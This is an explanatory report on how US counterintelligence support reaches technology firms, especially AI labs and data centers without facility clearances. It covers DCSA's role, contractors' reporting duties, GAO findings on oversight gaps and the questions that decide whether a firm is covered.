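# Counterintelligence support for technology firms outside the cleared defense industrial base

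## What counterintelligence support is and why a clearance decides who gets it

Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying, recruitment and sabotage by foreign governments or those acting for them. Governments do it mainly to protect their own secrets, but they also help companies, which hold much that foreign services want. In the United States, the help a company can count on depends largely on whether it has a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company or one of its sites may have access to classified information. A company with a clearance, known as a cleared contractor, has an assigned agency, a channel for reporting suspicious approaches and regular threat information. An uncleared firm has only the help it can arrange for itself, usually starting with the nearest FBI field office.

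Most AI companies are uncleared, and so are many companies in the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the US military), because they never handle classified documents. A firm can therefore sell to the Pentagon, or own technology that a foreign government badly wants, and still not get counterintelligence support.

### How counterintelligence differs from ordinary security

*Executive Order 12333* (1981) sets out the official American definition of counterintelligence and, as amended in 2008, still governs the country's intelligence agencies. The definition covers information and activities meant to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organizations or persons. It also includes international terrorism, which has little bearing on a software company.

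Under this definition, whether something is a counterintelligence matter depends on who is behind it. Ordinary corporate security uses badges, background checks and inquiries into missing laptops to guard against loss, whoever causes it. If a security manager discovers that an engineer has copied design files, the company will cut off the engineer's access and call its lawyers, whether the files were going to a rival, the engineer's own startup or China's Ministry of State Security. Counterintelligence investigators mainly need to find out where the files were going, because a foreign service that loses one source will look for another, and the officer who recruited this engineer may well be talking to people at other firms.

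Cybersecurity protects computers and networks. It overlaps with counterintelligence when a foreign service breaks into a network, but much spying involves no break-in. Such spying may start with a paid consulting offer, a conference invitation, or an investor who asks for more technical detail than the investment requires. Leon Ding, whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026, didn't need to hack Google from outside because he worked there as an engineer. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress about the case in 2026. According to Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material on AI while setting up a business in China without telling anyone at the company.

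Few companies are set up to deal with this. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), a federal coordinating office, calls counterintelligence "not a typical corporate function." Its *Economic Espionage* explains that protective measures use up money that could pay for growth, and that shareholders push companies into foreign markets where they are easier to spy on. Even a rich company that can hire retired FBI agents cannot buy intercepted communications or the reports of a source inside a foreign service. It also cannot lawfully do most of what the official definition of counterintelligence covers. With narrow exceptions, the 1981 White House order lets only the FBI, among intelligence agencies, conduct physical searches without consent and physical surveillance of Americans inside the country.

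### Six services

Counterintelligence support is the help a government gives an organization against foreign spying. It consists of six services, and the simplest way to judge any existing or proposed arrangement is to check which of them a firm gets.

| Service | What the firm receives | What the government needs in order to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| General threat information | Bulletins and briefings on which technologies foreign services want and how they go after them | Analysis that it can release |
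| Training | Instruction for staff in recognizing and reporting an approach | Instructors or course material |
| A named contact | A particular official who knows the firm and takes its calls | Staff time, for as long as the relationship lasts |
| Assessment of reports | An opinion on whether an odd email, visitor or job offer fits a known pattern | The firm's report, and an analyst who can check it against intelligence holdings |
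| Specific warnings | Notice that a foreign service is, or may be, targeting this firm or someone in it | Intelligence about the firm, and permission to disclose it |
| Investigation | An official inquiry into suspected spying, using powers that no firm has | Legal authority, agents and grounds to open a case |

The cost of adding one more firm varies widely from row to row. Sending a bulletin to ten thousand companies costs little more than sending it to ten, and NCSC already publishes some for anyone to read, including guidance for emerging technology companies and their investors. The expense starts with providing a named contact. That contact is valuable because a firm that knows nobody in government has trouble getting a report assessed, and an agency may not know whom to warn at the firm.

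Specific warnings, which officials usually call defensive briefings, are the hardest kind of support to extend to uncleared firms. The intelligence behind them is often classified, and these firms may have no one who can lawfully hear it. Sharing it can also expose the source. Agencies can sometimes give a less specific, unclassified version, but it may be too vague to act on.

Investigation fits awkwardly among the six forms of support because it serves the government first. Agents may prefer to watch a suspect for months when the employer wants that person gone within days, and they may tell the employer very little in the meantime. But investigation is the only one of the six that can establish who was behind an approach and lead to action against them.

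Cleared companies have had most of these for years. The Defense Security Service (DSS), the predecessor of the agency that supports them today, gave them analysis of foreign threats so they could work out remedies. It also stationed special agents around the country to help facility security officers, the employees who manage security at cleared sites, recognize and report attempts to obtain classified or sensitive technology.

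### The agencies involved

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is the Pentagon agency that oversees and supports most cleared contractors. DCSA's *Industrial Security (IS)* (2025) describes it as the main point of contact between the federal government and industry on these matters, acting for the Defense Department and 35 other departments and agencies. DCSA's *Counterintelligence and Insider Threat* limits its counterintelligence mission to threats against the agency itself, "the trusted workforce and the cleared national industrial base," which leaves out AI companies without a clearance.

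The FBI is the lead agency for counterintelligence inside the United States. The 1981 order makes its director responsible for coordinating this work across agencies, and the bureau also investigates cases itself. Its responsibility does not depend on a firm having a contract or a clearance, which is why uncleared firms turn to it.

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have an investigative service with counterintelligence agents: the Army Counterintelligence Command, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. They can help a company that is building something for their branch. But the order directs the Defense Department to conduct counterintelligence to support its own components, so these services have little reason to get involved with a firm that has no military customer.

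The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, partly for counterintelligence, and may therefore be the first to learn that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a company. It does not send agents to investigate employees. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the agency was working with AI firms to counter foreign spying.

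NCSC, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, writes the national counterintelligence strategy, coordinates the other agencies and does outreach. A firm would go to it more for published guidance than for help with a live case. In late 2025, NCSC's home page listed outreach to private companies "at risk of foreign intelligence penetration" as one of its main tasks. The 2026 version refers more generally to raising awareness among federal departments, universities and the private sector, though it still lists "outreach, watch, and warning" among NCSC's duties. This small change in wording is weak evidence that the work itself has changed.

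### Why the line follows classified information

The current line between cleared and uncleared companies dates from January 6, 1993, when President George H. W. Bush signed *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The order's rationale was that contractors need classified information for some government work, and that this information needs the same protection in a contractor's building as in a government one. The order was also meant to replace overlapping requirements with a single program.

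The Secretary of Defense issues the program's operating manual, the NISPOM, which is now a binding regulation, and inspects and monitors companies that need or store classified information. The rules cover every stage of a contract from bidding to termination, and officials may inspect a company only under the terms of a contract, license, grant or regulation. If a company does no classified work, the program has nothing to protect there and officials have no legal basis to visit.

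The order sets rules for protecting government secrets in private hands and does not provide for counterintelligence help. Adding that help makes sense because if the Pentagon requires a contractor to guard a secret, it has good reason to tell the contractor who is trying to steal it, and its officials already visit the site. But the help then reaches only the companies that the rules cover. A small machine shop that makes one part for a classified aircraft is covered, while a frontier AI lab (a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models) can be left out even if its technology is worth many times more to a foreign government.

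The order's working provisions all concern classified information and the companies that have access to it, although its stated purpose also includes preserving the nation's "economic and technological interests," which could suggest a broader scope.

A 2015 amendment widened the program by bringing in the Department of Homeland Security, which can now determine that companies are eligible for classified information as part of a program to protect critical infrastructure. These include companies whose tie to the government is an agreement with that program. A firm therefore does not always need an ordinary defense contract to qualify for counterintelligence support, but it still needs access to classified information.

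There is a reasonable case for limiting support to cleared companies. The rule is easy to administer because a company either has a clearance or does not, whereas officials could argue for years over which technologies matter most. Cleared contractors also accept inspections and reporting duties in exchange for the support. And the government is protecting its own secrets, whereas a private firm can be expected to pay for at least some of the protection of its trade secrets.

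The government has discretion over whether to help uncleared firms. The 1981 order instructs the heads of intelligence agencies to facilitate sharing intelligence with private companies "as appropriate" and as the law or the President directs. It also states that it creates no enforceable right against the government, so an uncleared firm may well receive a warning but has no claim to one under the order.

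### The argument that the targets have moved

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Former officials told it that American counterintelligence had not kept up as the things worth stealing moved into private companies. If they are right, a system that bases support on access to classified information is missing some of the main targets, though the officials do not appear to have discussed facility clearances.

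Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush who now runs a security institute at Auburn University, argued that counterintelligence needed rethinking because the government is no longer the only holder of secrets that foreign services want. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that he granted these services would always want the secrets of American intelligence agencies, but said of China's Ministry of State Security that today "you're looking at frontier model companies."

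H.R. McMaster, national security advisor in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind." He said this was because counterterrorism work after 2001 had taken people and money away from tracking China's attempts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, said that the range of targets had widened and now included private companies in particular. The Indian news agency IANS reported that he told the committee that private companies were driving AI development, which left the government less able to understand or shape it. A government agency that does not understand what a company has built will struggle to judge which parts of it a foreign intelligence service would want.

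These diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is that support is limited to classified work, the government could extend it to other firms. That would achieve little if McMaster is right that there are too few counterintelligence officers, since the same officers would have to cover more companies. More officers would not help much with Buchanan's problem unless some of them understood AI. Feith has since expanded on the argument about location before the same committee, saying that sensitive technology was once largely in government laboratories, classified programs and a fairly bounded defense industry, and that an extraordinary share of it is now in commercial hands.

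Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, was sympathetic. In his opening statement, in *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), he called for stronger public-private partnerships and said that the intelligence agencies had to keep adapting, "especially in the counterintelligence space." He also insisted on rigorous oversight and respect for civil liberties. These safeguards are especially relevant here because helping a company against spies can involve government officials scrutinizing its employees.

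All of this is the judgment of former officials, not measurement. Their reported remarks include no count of foreign approaches to AI companies and no comparison of what cleared and uncleared firms lose. Counterintelligence was also only part of what they had come to discuss. The Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2026) lists the main themes of McMaster's testimony as hostile states, disruptive technologies, Chinese economic aggression and political subversion. *25 Years After 9/11*, the written testimony of a fourth witness, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names companies among the targets of Chinese operations and calls American intelligence efforts "far too siloed, under-resourced," but it also gives no figures on spying against AI firms.

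Better numbers would be hard to produce, partly because reporting duties depend on clearance. Cleared contractors must report suspicious contacts, and DCSA (2025) puts the total in the tens of thousands a year. Uncleared firms have no equivalent duty, and no single agency collects what they notice. A small number of known cases among AI companies could therefore mean that foreign services seldom target them, or that nobody is counting the attempts.

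The government has gone further for quantum computing, another technology largely in private and university hands. Defense One noted at the time of the hearing that recent executive orders told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spying. The White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced American AI systems, but had not set up a similar dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI.

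## What a cleared contractor receives from DCSA and owes in return

A company joins the National Industrial Security Program when DCSA grants it a facility clearance. The company must then follow the NISPOM, and DCSA must check that it does. Counterintelligence help comes through many of the officials who check compliance, and it depends on the reports of foreign approaches that contractors must file. *Reporting the Threat*, DCSA's guide for cleared companies, calls this reporting the agency's "primary tool" for identifying attempts to collect information from them.

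### Who deals with whom

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires every cleared contractor to fill three posts. The senior management official answers for the site and cannot delegate that accountability. This official appoints a facility security officer, who directs security measures, and an insider threat official, who runs the company's program for spotting employees who might misuse their access. All three must hold clearances at the facility's level and, with rare exceptions, be US citizens.

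One employee may hold several of these posts, so security at a small company can fall to someone with another full-time job. A DCSA employee described an owner who was also the security officer and said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer," according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a review of DCSA by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

A cleared contractor deals mostly with a DCSA industrial security representative. According to GAO, these representatives conduct formal security reviews, give informal advice and receive reports of suspicious contacts and security violations. A contractor with classified computer systems also deals with a DCSA cybersecurity specialist.

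DCSA's counterintelligence special agents serve as a "point of contact for cleared industry partners" and also do collection and analysis, according to a recruiting notice, ClearedCareers' *Counterintelligence Special Agent (CISA)*. DCSA (2021), in a brochure on personal contacts, tells employees to report a suspicious conversation to their facility security officer or to DCSA's counterintelligence representative. An uncleared firm has to find its own named contact.

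### What the company owes

The company's insider threat program must gather, combine and report information that indicates a potential or actual insider threat. The company must brief employees when they receive a clearance, give them refresher training, and debrief them when the clearance ends. It must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that it has done the inspection and fixed the problems it found.

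DCSA then conducts its own reviews. Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or operate under an agreement to contain foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and one every 18 months for the rest. DCSA usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and it can examine any area under the contractor's control. It rates the company on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. For serious failures, it can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified contracts, and eventually revoke the clearance.

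A cleared contractor must also cooperate with investigators. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to arrange private interviews with its employees during working hours and, on request, to hand over personnel, security and supervisory files on anyone under investigation. An uncleared firm has no standing obligation like this, and its lawyers might object to one.

The reporting duties are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. Most reports go to the contractor's "cognizant security agency," which for most contractors is the Defense Department. DCSA handles the reports for the department.

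| What has happened | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity at any company location | The nearest FBI field office, in writing, with a copy to DCSA |
| A suspicious contact with a cleared employee, or an attempt to gain unauthorized access to the cleared facility | DCSA |
| Adverse information, which casts doubt on an employee's fitness to hold a clearance | DCSA |
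| A change in ownership or senior management, or a material change in foreign ties | DCSA |
| Loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information | DCSA, in an initial report and then a final one |
| A cyber incident on a classified system | The Defense Department's designated security office, immediately |

A company may telephone the FBI first, but it must follow up in writing regardless of what the bureau does with the information. "Possible" espionage is enough for a report to the FBI, and the threshold for a suspicious contact report is even lower. That report covers any effort by a person of any nationality to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit that employee. Many approaches could fit both descriptions, and a security officer who is unsure can report to both the FBI and DCSA.

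The suspicious contact rule mostly concerns employees with clearances. If a recruiter for a foreign service writes to an uncleared programmer at a cleared company and asks only about commercial software, the company may have no duty to file a suspicious contact report, although it can still tell DCSA. Even at cleared companies, then, the duty to report depends more on an employee's access to classified information than on the value of what the employee knows.

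Contractors get some legal protection in return for reporting. The Code of Federal Regulations cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision, in noting that a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report that the rules or its contracts require. The protection matters because these reports can damage careers. Contractors still may not base adverse information reports on rumor or innuendo. An uncleared firm that volunteers its suspicions to the government is not making a required report, so it cannot count on this protection.

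### What DCSA provides

DCSA trains contractor personnel, who completed 338,136 courses related to the program in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. One person can complete several courses, so the total doesn't show how many people DCSA trained. It also doesn't measure whether they would recognize an approach by a foreign intelligence service. Facility security officers have their own curriculum, with versions for sites that hold classified material and sites that don't.

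DCSA also supplies threat information. Its main public product, the annual report *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, describes what foreign collectors wanted from cleared industry and how they tried to get it. An uncleared firm can read the public version but needs a clearance to read classified versions, which can go into more detail. The rules require a contractor's senior management official to make decisions based on classified threat reporting. A clearance makes intelligence easier to share, but a company cleared only to the Secret level still cannot receive a Top Secret warning.

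Much of the remaining help comes through conversations with DCSA staff. In several GAO focus groups, DCSA regional staff said that keeping in touch with companies between security reviews lowered risk. One participant said that most visits to industry were not security reviews, and that "advise and assist" visits did more to manage risk. Another reported speaking at least monthly with the larger, more complex companies. A small company with little classified work probably won't get as much attention, because DCSA directs its limited time toward facilities with critical technologies and other signs of higher risk.

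### An offer of money for a white paper

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance works for a company that makes radar components for the Navy. An unfamiliar consulting firm emails the engineer and offers $2,000 for a short white paper on trends in radar design to help an unnamed client. The email doesn't mention classified information.

The offer could be genuine, since companies do pay outside specialists for advice. But DCSA's *Elicitation* (2025), a bulletin on drawing information out of people without their noticing, lists requests for help with white papers as one technique. Such a request is a way to flatter the expert and find out what that person knows and has access to, and the requests that follow may matter more.

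A recent federal case followed much the same pattern. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 internet domains, most of them for fake consulting companies, that it linked to suspected Chinese agents. According to the government's affidavit, the people behind the domains had advertised vague consulting jobs since November 2023, paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed recruits for "insider" information. Their targets included current and former clearance holders. The people behind the domains have denied that any foreign government was involved.

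**The engineer reports the email.** The engineer should tell the facility security officer about the email without replying to it or deleting it. A reply could encourage the sender, and deleting the message would destroy evidence. All the later steps depend on this report, but employees often don't make one. The DCSA bulletin cites a 2020 experiment by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, in which only 35% of employees who received an unambiguous approach on LinkedIn reported it.

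*Expert Networks*, an April 2025 presentation by Jonathan Pyzynski, describes a real case at Lockheed Martin. An "expert network," a business that sells its clients conversations with specialists, emailed a cleared employee. Unaware of the security rules despite having completed the annual training, the employee agreed to a paid call and did not plan to report it. An alert led the company's counterintelligence staff to step in within 48 hours of the contact. The FBI later interviewed the employee, whose record received an adverse entry. The employee agreed to report any further contact from the network, and four more approaches came over the next few weeks.

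Lockheed caught the approach because it had its own counterintelligence staff and some means of alerting them. At a smaller company with neither, the approach could have gone undetected if the employee stayed silent. The adverse entry also points to a weakness in the arrangement, which protects employees who report at once but can end the career of someone who reports after taking the money. DCSA may most need to hear from that person.

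The facility security officer would want to know whether the engineer replied and whether colleagues received the same offer, and then sends DCSA a suspicious contact report. The email alone might not look like possible espionage, but if the engineer had already sent a draft and the client had come back asking for unpublished test results, the officer should also write to the nearest FBI field office and copy DCSA.

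The industrial security representative receives the report, and DCSA's counterintelligence staff can compare it with other companies' reports and with intelligence. They try to work out whether a foreign entity was probably behind the email and whether it wanted classified information or a hold over a cleared employee. The main advantage of a central channel is that DCSA may be able to see that the same sender wrote to a dozen radar engineers at six companies, even if one company saw only a single odd message.

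DCSA's software hinders this work. The agency uses the National Industrial Security System, a web-based database, to manage its oversight of companies. GAO found that counterintelligence officials could not move data from it to classified systems, which made the data less useful. Checking those records against classified intelligence therefore takes extra effort when speed could matter.

If the email looks like the work of a foreign intelligence service, DCSA must refer the case to another agency. DoD (2016), the Defense Department's instruction on counterintelligence investigations, allows only the military branches' counterintelligence organizations to conduct them within the department. A case at a company making Navy radar parts, for example, could go to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. The case may also go to the FBI, which works with DCSA on arrests.

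A company that reports a suspicious contact may or may not hear back from DCSA. An agent may call with advice, ask for the original message or brief the team of the engineer who received it. DCSA may later warn the company that the sender has approached other contractors. The reporting rules place duties only on the contractor. They set no deadline for DCSA to reply and don't require it to explain its conclusions. Once investigators have a case, they may have good reasons to keep quiet. For many reports, the only visible result may be that they are counted in the next annual threat report.

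### What the annual figures can show

The latest edition of that report, which DCSA released in January 2026, covers fiscal 2024. That year, DCSA oversaw about 13,000 cleared facilities and received over 32,000 suspicious contact reports. It judged over 2,700 incidents to be illicit attempts to obtain information or technology, or to compromise a cleared employee. That is about 2.5 reports per facility and about one incident for every 12 reports.

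A large weapons plant might file hundreds of reports a year while many small offices file none, so the average of 2.5 may not describe a typical facility. The contacts outside the 8% weren't necessarily harmless. DCSA may have had too little information to judge some of them, and several reports may describe the same incident.

A DCSA official gave a noticeably higher estimate in 2025. Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quoted him as saying that the agency receives 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and distills them into 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. That would be 13% to 17%. He may have been counting credible reports where the annual report counts incidents, or speaking loosely. The share of reports that reflect real foreign targeting depends a good deal on the definition, and the 8% figure is too uncertain for planning another program's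 workload.

Neither figure includes unreported contacts, so the actual number could be much higher, depending on the unknown reporting rate. If employees across cleared industry reported at the 35% rate in the MITRE experiment, 32,000 reports would represent about 91,000 contacts. That isn't a reliable estimate, because it rests on one experiment with LinkedIn approaches, real approaches are often harder to recognize, and several employees may report the same contact.

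For the same reason, the upward trend is hard to interpret. HSToday, a homeland security news site, put the fiscal 2021 total at nearly 24,000, so reports rose by about a third in three years. Foreign services may have become busier, or companies may have become better at reporting. When DCSA (2026) announced the latest findings, it also launched an awareness campaign and urged companies to file more reports, so future totals could go up even if the number of approaches doesn't.

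By method, résumés sent to cleared companies accounted for 28% of reported collection attempts. The exploitation of experts, which includes paid consultations like the white-paper offer, accounted for 21%, and business activities such as partnerships and supplier relationships for 16%. Email was the most common route, at 32%, and entities from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43% of incidents. The figures cover only what cleared companies noticed and reported, so they will leave out the subtlest approaches. But a fake job applicant can target an AI company as easily as an aircraft manufacturer, so a firm with no clearance can also use the list of methods to decide which staff to train first.

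### How well the arrangement works

GAO spent 18 months examining how DCSA oversees cleared contractors and published the results in April 2026. Its auditors held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about a quarter of that workforce, and analyzed five years of figures.

| Fiscal year | Spending (millions) | Staff | Security reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $109.4 | 400 | 49 |
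| 2022 | $103.7 | 412 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | $102.8 | 394 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | $139.0 | 403 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | $163.2 | 479 | 4,634 |

The pandemic explains the low numbers at the start. DCSA has since recovered, but not to the level its own rules require. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review and DCSA completed 3,618. At the 2025 pace, it would take nearly three years to visit every facility once, compared with a baseline of 12 or 18 months. DCSA officials told GAO they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

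Between 2023 and 2025 the number of reviews DCSA completed rose by 28%, while spending rose by 59%, in part to develop a replacement for the database and add staff. Of the 76 positions that DCSA gained in 2025, 42 went to headquarters, in part to vet companies for foreign ties. In 2023 the agency had proposed adding more than 400 people who inspect facilities or supervise inspections, and had warned that it could properly oversee only 25% to 30% of cleared industry. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees it had not acted on the proposal, citing a lack of data and of links to policy requirements.

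Security violations are a weaker sign of spying than they might seem. DCSA documented 815 in fiscal 2025, but nearly 60% were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. In a data spill, classified information ends up on an unclassified system, often through carelessness. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, which suggests that at least this part of the reporting system works. DCSA had closed about 70% of the 815 by September 2025, after an average of 67 days.

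At the end of the fiscal year, DCSA had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record, meaning weaknesses that contractors had not yet fixed. Of these, 137 concerned reporting, which includes failures to report suspicious contacts and adverse information, and 204 concerned training and briefings. Some cleared companies therefore fall short on duties that are supposed to help detect foreign approaches.

Insider threat programs have similar problems. Participants in half of the focus groups said many companies did not run them effectively, and some described programs that existed mainly on paper. One participant recalled asking a five-person company about its program and hearing, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." That may be a sensible approach for five people who share an office, but it also shows how little a formal requirement can add at a very small firm.

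DCSA has trouble seeing regional patterns as well. Headquarters sends a spreadsheet of national data every two weeks, but participants in seven focus groups found it of limited use. GAO concluded that regional staff needed better tools to identify trends in their own areas. The regions differ, with the Mid-Atlantic alone having about 45% of the facilities with foreign ownership, control or influence. The final part of the replacement database, which may help, is not due until fiscal 2028.

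The harshest complaints concerned the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which oversees about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material on site and whose employees see it at government buildings or other contractors' sites. DCSA set up the center in 2019 so that regional staff could concentrate on riskier facilities. In June 2025 it had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors, or about one person for every 86 facilities. All 12 focus groups criticized it. Participants described slow or "cookie-cutter" responses to companies and said that facilities came back from the center in poor shape.

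These critics work for the regional offices that have to take problem facilities back, so they are not neutral. But the center's own leaders agreed that it was short of staff and had trouble measuring results. A technology firm that obtained a clearance just to discuss classified matters at a government site could end up under this center, unless foreign ownership or work on a critical technology kept it with a regional office. Such a firm would be a cleared contractor but might still struggle to get a prompt answer.

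GAO reports much less about the counterintelligence specialists. Special agents took part in four of the focus groups alongside cybersecurity specialists, and regional counterintelligence managers joined other groups. One participant said that more inspectors and counterintelligence agents would let DCSA visit more facilities each year. But GAO gives no separate headcount for the agents, and the positions it lists from the 2023 proposal don't include them. It also didn't measure how quickly DCSA assesses suspicious contact reports, how often companies hear back, or whether warnings prevent losses. Its review is good evidence that oversight is stretched, but only indirect evidence about the quality of counterintelligence help.

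The specialists' workload was also set to grow. In a summary of new foreign ownership rules, DCSA (2024) projected that its counterintelligence reviews of companies with foreign ties would rise from just over 200 a year to 4,300 by 2025 or 2026, while the deadline for each fell from 25 days to 12. It planned to increase its analysts from 10 to 80, but each would still have about 54 reviews a year, up from about 20. The rules cover many defense contracts above $5 million, including some that require no facility clearance. DCSA may therefore review some uncleared firms' foreign ties without giving those firms an agent to call about suspicious emails.

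## Working out whether a firm is covered, and which firms are not

It isn't always obvious whether a firm can use DCSA's channel, even to people who work there. A company may hold a clearance for one subsidiary in Virginia while the engineers who build its most valuable technology work for another subsidiary in California. Five questions, taken in order, sort out most cases:

1. Does the firm hold a facility clearance, and for which legal entity or site?
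2. Does that clearance reach the people and systems that hold the valuable technology?
3. Does the firm have an unclassified defense contract?
4. Does it run critical infrastructure?
5. Does it develop a frontier model?

Only a firm that answers yes to both of the first two questions can count on support. The other answers affect which agencies have a reason to help if the firm asks.

### Finding the clearance

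The quickest way for someone inside a company to find out whether it is cleared is to ask who its facility security officer is. Every cleared company must have one, so a company without one isn't cleared. The officer can supply the exact legal name on the clearance, its level and its current status. Status matters because DCSA can issue an interim clearance before it finishes its checks, and can end a full one when the company no longer needs classified access. GAO puts DCSA's share of the government's classified contracts at 90% to 95%, so the officer will nearly always be dealing with DCSA.

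Outsiders have less information about whether a firm is cleared. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), forbids a company to use its clearance in advertising or promotion, although it may advertise jobs that require a clearance. A firm recruiting engineers with Top Secret clearances probably does classified work somewhere, but a firm whose website never mentions a clearance may still have one.

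A firm may seem to have a facility clearance when it doesn't. An engineer may still hold a personal clearance from an earlier job, but that doesn't clear the new employer. Passing FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud products, doesn't show that a firm is cleared either, because even the highest FedRAMP level covers only unclassified information. A lab's model may also run on a classified network without the lab having a clearance, because a cleared contractor can put it there and the lab may never see anything classified.

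DCSA clears legal entities, not brands, and it processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. When the subsidiary will do all the classified work, the government may formally exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing the parent, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. In a briefing for small businesses, DCSA (2024) listed "exclusion resolutions" among the papers parent companies must submit. If a company's lawyers find one, it will show which part of the group has no access.

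When a single legal entity has several offices, the home office must hold a clearance at least as high as that of any branch, and DCSA clears a branch only if the branch needs access to classified information. A joint venture must be a separate legal entity to qualify, so two companies that only sign a contract to work together can't get a clearance for the venture. A company can also hold a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract or circumstance, and DCSA will confirm that clearance only to the agency that requested it.

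### Whether it covers what a spy would want

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 50 hold clearances and adapt its models for the military. The other 1,950 include everyone training the next model. That model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model, are produced by training and stored on commercial servers. The lab is a cleared contractor, but a foreign intelligence service has good reason to approach one of the employees without clearances.

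If it does, the lab may have no duty to send DCSA a suspicious contact report. It must still report possible espionage to the FBI, but it would first have to recognize the approach as possible espionage, and the people most likely to be approached may have had none of the training that cleared staff get.

A security manager can check this in an afternoon by listing the people and systems whose loss would hurt the company most, then marking those that are both inside the cleared entity and involved in classified work. If few are marked, the company should plan as though it had no clearance. Unlike an uncleared firm, it will still have a facility security officer who already knows someone at DCSA and can pass on a worrying report from elsewhere in the company. DCSA may help, though its mission gives it less reason to.

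### What the remaining questions add

An unclassified defense contract doesn't get a firm a DCSA representative, but it can give a military counterintelligence service a reason to take an interest in the firm. It may also lead DCSA to review the firm's foreign ties.

Operators of critical infrastructure have a separate route to coverage through the Department of Homeland Security's program, which the eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* lists as the "classified critical infrastructure protection program." The department must still find each company eligible.

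Developing a frontier model does not entitle a company to counterintelligence support. A company can get a clearance only if the government needs it to have classified access, it is incorporated and located in the United States, it has a record of lawful conduct, and its managers are cleared. The value of its technology is not a criterion. The NSA's reported work with AI companies suggests that frontier labs are more likely than most uncleared firms to get officials' attention, but agencies can choose whether to give it.

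### Firms covered only in part

Coverage can differ within one company, most clearly in a large cloud company with a cleared unit and a separate AI lab. Its government cloud business may have a DCSA representative, regular briefings and staff who are used to reporting suspicious emails. If the AI lab is a different subsidiary and does no classified work, it is not entitled to the same support, even if both businesses report to the same chief executive. If the lab is a division of the cleared entity, it is part of the legal entity that holds the clearance, but its researchers may be no better protected in practice.

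The company can narrow this gap without asking anyone's permission. It can have the lab's security team report foreign approaches to the cleared unit's facility security officer, and give the lab's staff the same unclassified training. It can't share classified warnings with the lab's managers unless they are cleared for them and have a need to know, so the officer may learn of a threat to the lab and be unable to explain it to the people there.

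A data center operator can be in much the same position. It may have one building cleared to host classified government systems and another that houses a commercial cluster for training AI models. A tenant's clearance doesn't pass to its landlord, so an operator whose only link to classified work is a cleared customer may have no clearance at all. Its technicians can still get close to the hardware that holds an AI lab's model weights.

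The infrastructure program might help such an operator, depending on how the government classifies it. Feith wants large data centers treated as critical grid infrastructure, which suggests that the government doesn't consistently do so now. He cites a fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data center demand switched rapidly from the grid to backup generators, causing voltage and frequency swings as far away as Chicago. The event wasn't an attack, but it shows why a foreign government might want to recruit someone at a data center for sabotage as well as theft. An operator that thinks only about its customers' secrets could miss that risk.

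### Firms the rules keep out

A company can't apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and only for work that requires classified access. A young lab with no government customer and no such work therefore can't get a clearance, even if it has just made a discovery that China's intelligence services would value highly.

Feith told Congress that Washington has no systematic way of noticing when a company crosses what he calls the "counterintelligence threshold," the point at which its technology becomes worth a foreign service's effort. He said officials tend to find out when the company wins a defense contract, happens to form the right government relationship, suffers an intrusion or discovers a problem with an insider. In the last two cases, the damage may already be done. A young lab can partly make up for this by introducing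 itself to the FBI before anything happens.

Even with a sponsor, a university spin-out with foreign investors can't be cleared while DCSA considers the degree of foreign ownership, control or influence over it inconsistent with the national interest. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines this by whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters at the company. A small passive stake is therefore very different from a board seat with a veto, and the government can sometimes accept measures that limit the foreign investor's power. In any case, the spin-out will have to account for 100% of its ownership, including the owners' citizenship or place of incorporation, according to DCSA's briefing.

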